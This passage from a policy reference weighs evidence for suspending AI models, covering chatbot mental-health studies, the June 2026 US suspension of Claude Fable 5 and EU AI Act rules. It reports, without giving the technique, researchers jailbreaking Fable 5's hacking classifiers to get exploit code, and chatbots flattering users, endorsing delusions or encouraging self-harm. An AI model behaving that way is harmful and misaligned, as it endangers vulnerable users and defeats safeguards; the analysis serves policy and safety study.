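If performance has fallen too far, the developer checks which groups of patients account for the fall, because a good average can hide a serious decline in one group. The test at each stage has a stated rate of false alarms. Current practice is much less strict. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had any plan for surveillance after release.

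Their proposal covers models that predict a diagnosis or a risk, and they deliberately leave out language models. Extending it to chatbots is hard because many conversations never produce a confirmed right answer. A hospital can eventually compare a predicted tumour with a biopsy, although even those results are often late or missing. The tests also assume independent cases, but messages from one user are related to each other.

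The tolerance carries over best to AI models. A developer with 100 million responses a day could detect a rise in the failure rate from 1.00% to 1.01% if it could judge enough of them, and almost any update will produce a difference of that size. Statistical significance alone would therefore be a useless reason to suspend a model, so the developer or the authority has to decide in advance how large an increase to tolerate.

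### Users who show signs of crisis

The most serious claims about harm to people are that chatbots worsen suicidal thinking or delusions. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15%, partly the same people, seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. With roughly 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 people a week might show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million signs of suicidal intent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

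These large numbers measure how many people in crisis use ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused the crisis. To estimate the harm, we would need to know how many of the same people would have had suicidal thoughts that week without a chatbot, and some certainly would have. The count would also rise if ChatGPT became better at getting suicidal people to talk and seek help.

The figures are uncertain even as a count. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting something so rare means tolerating some false positives. Suppose five users in 10,000 really show signs of psychosis, and the detector finds four of them but also flags three healthy users. The reported rate would be seven in 10,000, or 0.07%, and three of those seven would be false positives.

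### Reports without a comparison

Much of the other evidence consists of individual cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 survey reports of harm to mental health. The researchers judged that 102 clearly involved delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the belief. Of the 185 reports, four mentioned a death by suicide and about a third mentioned an earlier mental illness. The survey can show what such episodes look like but not how common they are, because it collected reports of harm and nobody knows how many users they came from.

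News coverage has the same weakness and is also prone to stimulated reporting, in which a widely publicised case can prompt other families to look for a chatbot's influence. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three suicides or suicide attempts that relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed to, and advises caution with journalists' accounts of dependence.

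There is often another possible cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes one patient. The drug may have caused the illness and the chatbot may have made it worse, but one case is not enough to separate their effects.

Some reports concern what a chatbot wrote, which is easier to check. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents, 14.7% of whom said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. If developers let researchers read the conversations, with the users' consent, the researchers could find out how many of the chatbots' replies really encouraged self-harm, but not how many of the adolescents acted on them.

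### Studies with a comparison

The largest search of medical records so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes on 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients with a psychotic illness that chatbot use appeared to have worsened. They compared these patients with 17 others who had psychosis but used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes, and with another 28 whose delusions were about AI but whose notes did not mention chatbot use.

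Of the 28 patients whose illness seemed worse, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 whose chatbot use seemed harmless and eight of the third group. This suggests people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable, but doctors may also ask about chatbots more carefully when a patient first falls ill. All the patients in the comparison had psychosis, so it cannot show whether chatbots make psychosis more likely. The researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

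Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, though that period was only a little over half of the time the search covered. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had begun to hear about the problem, so the count would probably have risen whichever model OpenAI had released. Bergson and colleagues write that their design cannot establish causation.

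They also consider their rate of 0.013% consistent with OpenAI's figures. This is weak support, because their rate is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are shares of ChatGPT users in a single week. Doctors would also have missed every patient who never mentioned a chatbot.

For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 adults in the spring of 2025. They found that 32.0% of those who used AI every day had at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for age, income and other differences, daily users still had 29% higher odds of depression. The association held for personal use but not for use at work or school.

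The survey measured AI use and depression at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. The researchers write that their results fit equally well with depression leading people to use AI more. Some evidence supports that direction. The review of adolescent mental health describes a long-term study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

A study that follows people over time can partly deal with this. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined posts by 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about having a Replika, a chatbot used as a friend or partner. They compared each user's posts in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They then compared this change with the change among similar people who discussed ChatGPT and its rivals, voice assistants, or no AI at all.

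In a made-up example, posts expressing loneliness rise from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% among the comparison group. The estimated effect of Replika is the difference between the two rises, 0.6 percentage points. Subtracting one rise from the other removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a bad winter. Yuan and colleagues found that language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased among Replika users relative to the comparison group. So did language about other people and expressions of grief, which they regard as partly healthy.

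The main weakness is the timing, because someone whose marriage has just ended may install Replika and write about loneliness in the same month. Matching people on their earlier posts will not account for the divorce. The researchers also measured what people wrote, which can change because a new forum makes it easier to be frank.

Random assignment avoids the bias that comes from people choosing whether to use a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's activations to create versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking, and randomly assigned each person to one. After a month, emotional health did not differ discernibly between users of the warm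 and cold versions, and the confidence interval excluded all but very small average effects.

People who talked to the chatbot about their feelings for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics with it. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers consider a sign of dependency.

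The trial mainly compared kinds of chatbot, so it does not show what would have happened without one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that addressed this question. Researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days, and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. The paper also mentions a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom volunteered that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These accounts have no comparison group, but neither do reports of harm, and an authority that counts those should count reports of benefit too.

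Neither trial could have detected a rare but severe harm. If a warm chatbot caused a delusional episode in one user in 10,000, the British trial would probably have produced no cases, but the same rate among 800 million users would mean 80,000 episodes. Results from ordinary adults who chat for ten minutes a day under supervision are also a poor guide to how a chatbot affects an isolated person who talks to it all night. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that users' problems tend to develop gradually over days or weeks, which short conversations are unlikely to reproduce.

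In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, and concluded that systematic studies were lacking. The later Vanderbilt study does not overturn this. Chatbots plausibly worsen delusions in some vulnerable people, and the case reports are hard to dismiss entirely, but nobody has a credible estimate of how many people chatbots harm or help.

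A developer could produce much better evidence by releasing a safer version gradually, to users chosen at random. To detect whether a harm had doubled from one to two in 10,000 users, it would need about 235,000 people in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. It would also need their permission to check hospital records or ask about their health. The study would show only whether one version is safer than the other, but an authority needs to know this to decide whether to suspend a new version and let people return to the old one.

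### The way around Fable 5's safeguards

When the US government acted against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it based its public case on a demonstrated failure. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations that protect computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

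Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past these safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about the finding on 11 June. The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 the next afternoon, and by about ten that evening both models were offline.

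The White House and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours in between. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). According to a source at Anthropic cited in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

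The order contained little evidence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The order still barred foreign nationals of every country. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass, although it had seen a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

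### What the bypass proved

Officials argued that the bypass gave access to dangerous hacking abilities, and that if researchers at Amazon could find it, so could a foreign adversary. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Anthropic had encouraged this view by describing its Mythos models as too dangerous for general release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it.

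Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities in the report were minor and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It tested this during the suspension and found that many less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code for exploiting one of them.

This comparison serves as a background rate. If an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, the bypass added almost nothing to the danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but the test is easy to repeat, and outside experts broadly agreed. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She regarded the model's behaviour as ordinary defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t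 think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, and dozens of other specialists signed an open letter against the order.

The comparison shows that Amazon's demonstration did not require an exceptional model, but it does not show what a skilled attacker could have done with the same technique, or a better one, on a harder target. There was some reason to worry about better techniques. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, who wrote on the day of the release that the institute's team had obtained malicious answers from Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row.

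This sounds more serious than what Amazon found. Davies called it substantial progress towards a universal bypass, which would defeat the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal bypass, which is compatible with Davies's account. It is not clear whether the institute's work influenced the US order.

### What nobody counted

Neither side published how often Amazon's technique worked, how many kinds of request it worked on or how many people had used it. A technique that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and only with expert help is much less dangerous than one that works the first time for anybody. Moussouris described a manual process with several steps, which suggests that the technique took some effort but doesn't show how often it succeeded.

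There was also no public evidence of harm. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, which would have strengthened the government's case considerably if true. But the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised it with the company. Anthropic also said that nobody had told it of any bypass that led to a harmful result. It was keeping customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate bypasses, so it could probably have searched for earlier uses of the technique, but neither of its statements about the suspension includes a count of them.

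Even a count of zero would have been only mildly reassuring, because the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than four days and victims of a cyberattack may not notice it for weeks. Past use is also a poor guide to what attackers will do once they learn of a bypass. It would have been more useful to know how reliably the technique worked and how much it would add to what attackers could already do. Amazon, Anthropic and the government could have measured both in a laboratory within days.

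The bypass was hardly evidence against Mythos 5, because its users already had permission to do much of what Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Officials had a separate worry about who those users were. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 that the government had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when officials asked. The worry about users might have justified restricting who had access, but it was unrelated to whether Fable 5's safeguards worked.

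### The new safeguard

During the suspension, the press reported that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many experts consider such safeguards impossible with current methods, so requiring them could have kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely. The government eventually accepted less. It let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

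Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind that figure. A 99% block rate also protects less well against an attacker than against an accident. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few responses that get through lack the detail an attacker would need, and its monitoring might well detect 100 attempts. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Users can see this drawback, but the benefit of the fix depends on how dangerous the bypass was.

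Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the two weeks of testing may have done more to end the suspension than the new classifier did. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Bove reports. He gave no technical reason, and nobody could measure such alignment.

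Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under its proposal, a bypass would be rated on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. There is too little public evidence to score it with any confidence on the other three.

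## Which standard to apply to AI models

The US government suspended Claude Fable 5 under export controls, which set no standard for how serious or how well understood an AI model's failure must be to justify suspension. The European Union's AI law usually requires an authority to show that a product breaks the rules, but seldom to show how it fails.

### European and US law at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If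 a patient is injured because a doctor relied on a system's misreading of a scan, the injury counts as indirect harm.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a developer must report an incident even if it does not know the failure mechanism. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and within 15 days of learning about the incident. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days.

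The draft guidance, however, explains causation in a way that could exclude many statistical signals. It treats a malfunction as the cause if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. Suppose 100 users of a system would fall ill anyway, and a fault raises the number to 150. The fault has harmed 50 people, but if nothing distinguishes the cases, each of the 150 has only a one in three chance of being one of them. The developer could then argue that the fault probably did not cause any given illness, and report none. Only a fault that more than doubled the rate would clearly pass the test. The phrase "reasonable likelihood" in the Act allows a looser reading, which would better fit the guidance's stated aim of detecting "potentially harmful patterns" early.

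According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority with "sufficient reason" to think that an AI system presents a risk first evaluates whether the system complies with the EU AI Act. If it does not, the authority orders the developer to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, and can impose a provisional ban if the developer fails to act. Article 82 separately covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. According to Springlex's *Article 79*, the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so either a count of failures or a demonstration of one could be enough to start an evaluation. An authority seeking a ban may find it easier to prove that the developer skipped a required test than that the system hurt anyone.

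Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under it, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It may also ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which is roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. Oddly, this test applies to the milder measure but not to withdrawal. A court would probably still expect strong evidence before a withdrawal, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

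Much of this law has little effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the rules will generally not cover a high-risk system already on the market until its design changes significantly. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), officials explained that no system legally counts as high-risk before the classification rules apply, so duties such as incident reporting apply to nobody until then.

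Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. But a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) limits the procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break the transparency rules, and for now it covers only the last two. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 93. If an ordinary chatbot began giving dangerous medical advice tomorrow, Article 93 would probably be the Commission's clearest route to a suspension.

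Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act appears to give officials express power to suspend a model. Both laws rely mainly on published safety plans, incident reports and fines.

### Four possible standards

An authority could refuse to suspend an AI model until someone has found the failure mechanism. Hardly anyone defends this rule openly for AI, but Daniel Elwell used similar reasoning to defend the FAA over the 737 MAX, as did ARC to defend its airbag inflators. A known mechanism shows which versions are affected and what repair would end the suspension. The rule would also restrain officials. They could not have been so vague about Fable 5 if they had first had to explain how its safeguards failed.

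A statistical signal could be enough to suspend an AI model, even without a known failure mechanism. The judges in *Wheels* accepted a count of failures as proof of a vehicle defect, and Onakpoya and colleagues wanted regulators to consider suspending medicines early, while still investigating. An injury is just as harmful when nobody can explain it. The argument is in some ways stronger for AI than for medicines, because a developer can rerun the same requests on two versions of a model.

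*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that if two explanations predict the same observations, no number of those observations can show which is true. For example, another thousand complaints about a chatbot will not show whether its answers have become worse or a newspaper story has prompted more people to complain. Rerunning saved requests will show whether the answers have become worse.

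In June 2026, US officials relied on a third possible ground, a demonstrated failure that they considered severe enough. The best argument for this standard is that some harms are too serious for an authority to wait until they occur. Suppose a tester shows that a model will help anyone make a weapon that could kill 10,000 people, and there is a one in 1,000 chance each month that someone will use it. The expected toll is ten deaths a month, even though no one has died yet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that AI policy should draw on adversarial testing and simulation as well as observed harm.

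The European Parliament and Council have adopted a narrower version of this standard for one kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. If a system was not designed for this purpose, the ban applies only when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and correct misuse. One successful bypass is therefore not enough to ban a system whose developer has reasonable safeguards and repairs them. A similar rule for hacking would have given Anthropic a fairly strong defence in June.

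A statistical signal or a demonstrated failure could justify a short suspension, which the developer could end by explaining the failure or containing it. Regulators already do something similar with medicines, as when the CDC postponed RotaShield vaccination.

On AI, Mukundan and colleagues come closest to this position. They mainly discuss claims that AI systems produce about people, as when an employer treats a prediction that an applicant will soon quit as evidence of laziness. They want the institution relying on such a claim to justify it for that particular use. If the justification fails, the institution should narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider any decisions the claim affected. Requiring a developer to justify returning a suspended model to use would extend the same burden, though they do not make that argument.

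### False alarms and slow explanations

Suppose an authority receives warnings about 100 AI models in a year, and 20 of those models are dangerous. If developers can explain one in five of the dangerous failures within a month, an authority that requires a known mechanism before suspending a model will leave 16 dangerous models in use for at least a month, but it will suspend very few harmless ones.

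Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a statistical test would catch 16 of them but also flag eight of the 80 harmless ones. A third of the suspensions would then be mistakes. How much those mistakes matter depends on how long they last. If each takes 90 days to correct, users lose a total of 720 days of service from harmless models. If developers can clear their models within ten days by rerunning saved requests, users lose at most 80. Short suspensions therefore reduce the service lost to each false alarm, though not the number of false alarms.

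A demonstration is rarely wrong about whether a failure exists, since anyone can repeat it. It is more likely to mislead people about how much the failure matters, because a model may reliably give a dangerous answer to a question that nobody outside a laboratory would ask.

A deadline is risky because a company losing money every day has a strong incentive to announce the first plausible explanation, much as Samsung did with the Galaxy Note 7. The authority should therefore test the repaired model whatever the explanation. It should also accept containment from a developer that has no explanation, because otherwise a model could stay offline for years while researchers try to understand it. The authority has to set a containment standard that developers can meet. They probably couldn't meet a demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass, like the one officials reportedly made over Fable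 5.

### Failures that every model shares

In *X-Cars*, the government struggled to prove a defect because cars with sound brakes also skid. Regulators face the same problem with AI models. All models sometimes invent facts, and a determined user can probably get past the safeguards of most of them. If any severe demonstrated failure were enough for a suspension, officials could suspend almost any model they disliked.

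Requiring a known failure mechanism does not settle which AI model to suspend. If researchers proved that models invent facts because training rewards confident guesses, that mechanism would apply to every model trained that way, so it would be no reason to suspend one in particular.

The usual remedy is to require that a model do worse than some comparison, either its previous version or its rivals. A bypass should count for little if other public models give the same help without one, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. But a comparison can hide a danger if every company's chatbots become worse at the same time, because none of them stands out. The authority then has to compare them with what people would do without a chatbot, which is much harder to measure. Any suspension also has to cover the whole group, because suspending one model would mostly send its users to another that is just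 as dangerous.

### When the replacement is worse

Evidence that a model does harm is never enough by itself to justify suspending it, because people will use something else. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to three in 10,000 medical questions and is suspended. Half of its users stop asking such questions, and the other half move to a rival that gives dangerous answers to eight in 10,000. For every 10,000 questions they asked before the suspension, users now receive four dangerous answers instead of three.

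Some replacements are also out of the authority's reach. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it, often with its safeguards removed.

The threshold probability addresses this objection because it includes the benefit that users lose, whereas the four standards concern only the evidence against the product. The authority should work it out separately for each available measure. If an older version can be restored within hours, users lose only whatever the new version did better, so fairly weak evidence can justify the change. The same evidence may be far too weak to justify a measure that removes the service altogether.

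### Data that only the developer has

An outside researcher can test a chatbot's answers but cannot count how many users received a bad one, rerun those users' requests or compare two training runs. If authorities acted only on statistical signals, a developer that kept poor records would be safer from suspension than one that counted its failures carefully. Requiring a known mechanism would benefit developers that understood little about their models' failures even more. An important advantage of demonstrations is that they depend less on the developer than the other kinds of evidence do.

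A developer that must justify ending a suspension no longer benefits from missing data, because the product stays offline without them. This can be unfair if the authority demands evidence that does not exist, such as proof that a model will never give a dangerous answer. A test on saved requests is a reasonable demand.

European officials already have some of the powers they would need. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for overseeing most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office order their developers to give it access, provide explanations and keep relevant data, with fines for those that refuse. Even if a developer has no explanation to give, an order can stop it from deleting the evidence.

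Preserving evidence of a fault can conflict with fixing it. Once the reporting rules take effect, Article 73 will require a developer to inform the authorities before it investigates an incident by altering the system in a way that might hide the cause. The draft guidance lists software updates and configuration changes among the alterations to consider. A developer that wants to correct a chatbot's instructions at midnight should not have to wait for an official to reply, and the Article requires only notice. The developer can also save an exact copy of the faulty version before changing anything, which was impossible with the 787's burnt batteries.

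### A decision procedure

A short suspension that the developer can end addresses these objections better than the other standards do, provided that the authority also reviews what users would lose. The procedure below combines such a suspension with that review. It is this reference's own proposal, and no authority has adopted it.

1. Send the same requests to the suspected version, the previous version and at least one rival. Record how often each fails and on which subjects.
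2. Estimate how likely it is that the suspected version is responsible and how many people it harms each week if so.
3. List the possible measures, from blocking one subject to suspending the whole model. For each, estimate the harm that users would suffer instead.
4. Choose the measure with the lowest expected harm, then check whether the choice survives other plausible values. If it does not, collect the evidence that would settle the matter.
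5. Publish the evidence, the condition for reinstatement and a date on which the order expires unless the authority renews it.

An authority facing urgent danger may have to act on rough estimates and make the first step's comparison afterwards. The fourth step's check comes from Mukundan and colleagues, who suggest that when evidence supports only a range of values, an authority should ask whether the action is justified throughout that range. This check is especially useful for AI because authorities have few settled figures to rely on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about managing the risks of the most capable systems.

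The expiry date needs a rule about delay. If the developer withholds data, the authority should renew the order and assume the worst plausible values for the missing data. If the authority is late with its own tests, the order should lapse unless the existing evidence still justifies it.

### A chatbot's dangerous medical advice

In this invented case, people have 20 million medical conversations a week with a chatbot. Its old version gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, or 2,000 a week. About one in 100 of those conversations leads to a serious injury, so the old version causes about 20 a week.

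The developer releases an update to its chatbot, and within days complaints about dangerous advice more than double. If the update has tripled the rate of dangerous advice, the chatbot will cause 60 serious injuries a week instead of 20. But the influenza season has just begun and a newspaper has written about the chatbot, so the increase in complaints may have another cause.

The developer can restore the old version within hours, but users would lose the new version's better recognition of emergencies, which prevents two serious injuries a week. If the update is to blame, it does harm equivalent to 40 extra injuries, so the threshold probability is 2 ÷ 40, or 5%.

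Suppose one update in 50 does this much damage, and a rise in complaints like this one is six times as likely after a damaging update as after a harmless one. The odds that the update is to blame are then:

(1 ÷ 49) × 6 = 6 ÷ 49, a probability of about 11%

The update is probably harmless, but 11% is above the threshold. The authority should therefore issue an order that requires the developer to restore the old version at once and expires in 14 days.

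Over the next two days, the developer sends 100,000 saved medical requests to both versions, and the authority's doctors judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The doctors find ten dangerous answers from the old version and 30 from the new one. This result is about 187 times as probable if the update tripled the rate of dangerous answers as if it changed nothing, so the probability that the update is to blame rises to about 96%. If the doctors had found ten from each version, that probability would have fallen below 1%, and the authority should have let the update return that day.

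The uncertainty in the test doesn't change the choice either. Thirty dangerous answers in 100,000 are consistent with a true rate of about 20 to 43 in 100,000. At those rates, the new version would cause 40 to 86 serious injuries a week. Restoring the old version would result in 22, including the two that the new version would have prevented.

The least certain number is the share of dangerous answers that lead to an injury, because rerunning requests cannot measure it. If the share were one in 1,000, the update would cause only four extra injuries a week and the threshold would rise to 50%. In that case, the authority should have left the update in use until the test was finished, and restored the old version afterwards.

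To reinstate the new version, the developer has to repair it and pass a test on another 100,000 unseen requests. The authority allows no more than 12 dangerous answers. A repaired version as safe as the old one would pass about 79% of the time, while one twice as dangerous would pass only about 4% of the time. The developer does not have to explain the fault, though having an explanation would probably help it pass. The authority should decide in advance when a developer that fails may try again, because a bad version would pass if it were tested enough times.

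### If no earlier version can return

Now suppose the old version has a serious security flaw, so the developer can run it in a laboratory but cannot offer it to the public. If the authority blocks all medical questions, it prevents every dangerous answer, but users also lose the good advice. Some will find help elsewhere, but suppose the rest suffer 70 serious injuries a week that the chatbot would have prevented.

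The table shows the expected number of serious injuries a week, including those that happen because users lose good advice.

| Measure | After the complaints (11%) | After the test (96%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the new version in use | 24 | 58 |
| Restore the old version, if possible | 22 | 22 |
| Block all medical questions | 70 | 70 |
| Block questions about medicine doses | Not yet considered | 24 |

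If the old version is unavailable, the authority should not block medical questions either when the complaints arrive or after the test, although by then the update is almost certainly to blame. Even if that were certain, the new version would cause 60 injuries a week, while blocking medical questions would lead to 70.

That conclusion is less certain than the decision to restore the old version. Blocking becomes the better choice if the new version gives dangerous advice in more than 3.5 conversations in 10,000, which is within the range consistent with the test results. The authority should therefore ask for a larger test. If the developer runs a million requests and the doctors find 300 dangerous answers, the range narrows to between 2.7 and 3.4 in 10,000. At every rate in that range, leaving the model in use is better than blocking all medical questions.

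The authority can probably do better still by finding out where the failures are. Suppose 24 of the new version's 30 dangerous answers in the first test concerned doses of medicines, compared with four of the old version's ten. On other medical subjects, each version gave six dangerous answers. The update seems to have damaged only the advice about doses. The authority noticed this pattern after looking at the results, so it should check whether the larger test shows it too.

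If it does, the developer can block questions about doses and direct users to a pharmacist. The remaining dangerous answers would cause 12 injuries a week. If losing good advice about doses caused another 12, the total would be 24, almost as low as if the developer had restored the old version. The developer can do this without knowing what the update changed inside the model.

The case for this measure also depends on how often dangerous advice leads to an injury. Blocking questions about doses prevents about 4,800 dangerous answers a week, so it does more good than harm only if at least one in 400 of them would have injured someone. An authority that doubts the rate is that high should try to follow up some of the users, with their consent, before making the block permanent.

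If the dangerous answers were instead spread evenly across all medical subjects, no narrow block would help. The authority would have to leave in use a model it knew was injuring people, while warning users and giving the developer a deadline to fix it. It should repeat the calculation whenever a safer chatbot becomes available, because the 70 injuries now counted against a suspension would fall once users had a better alternative.
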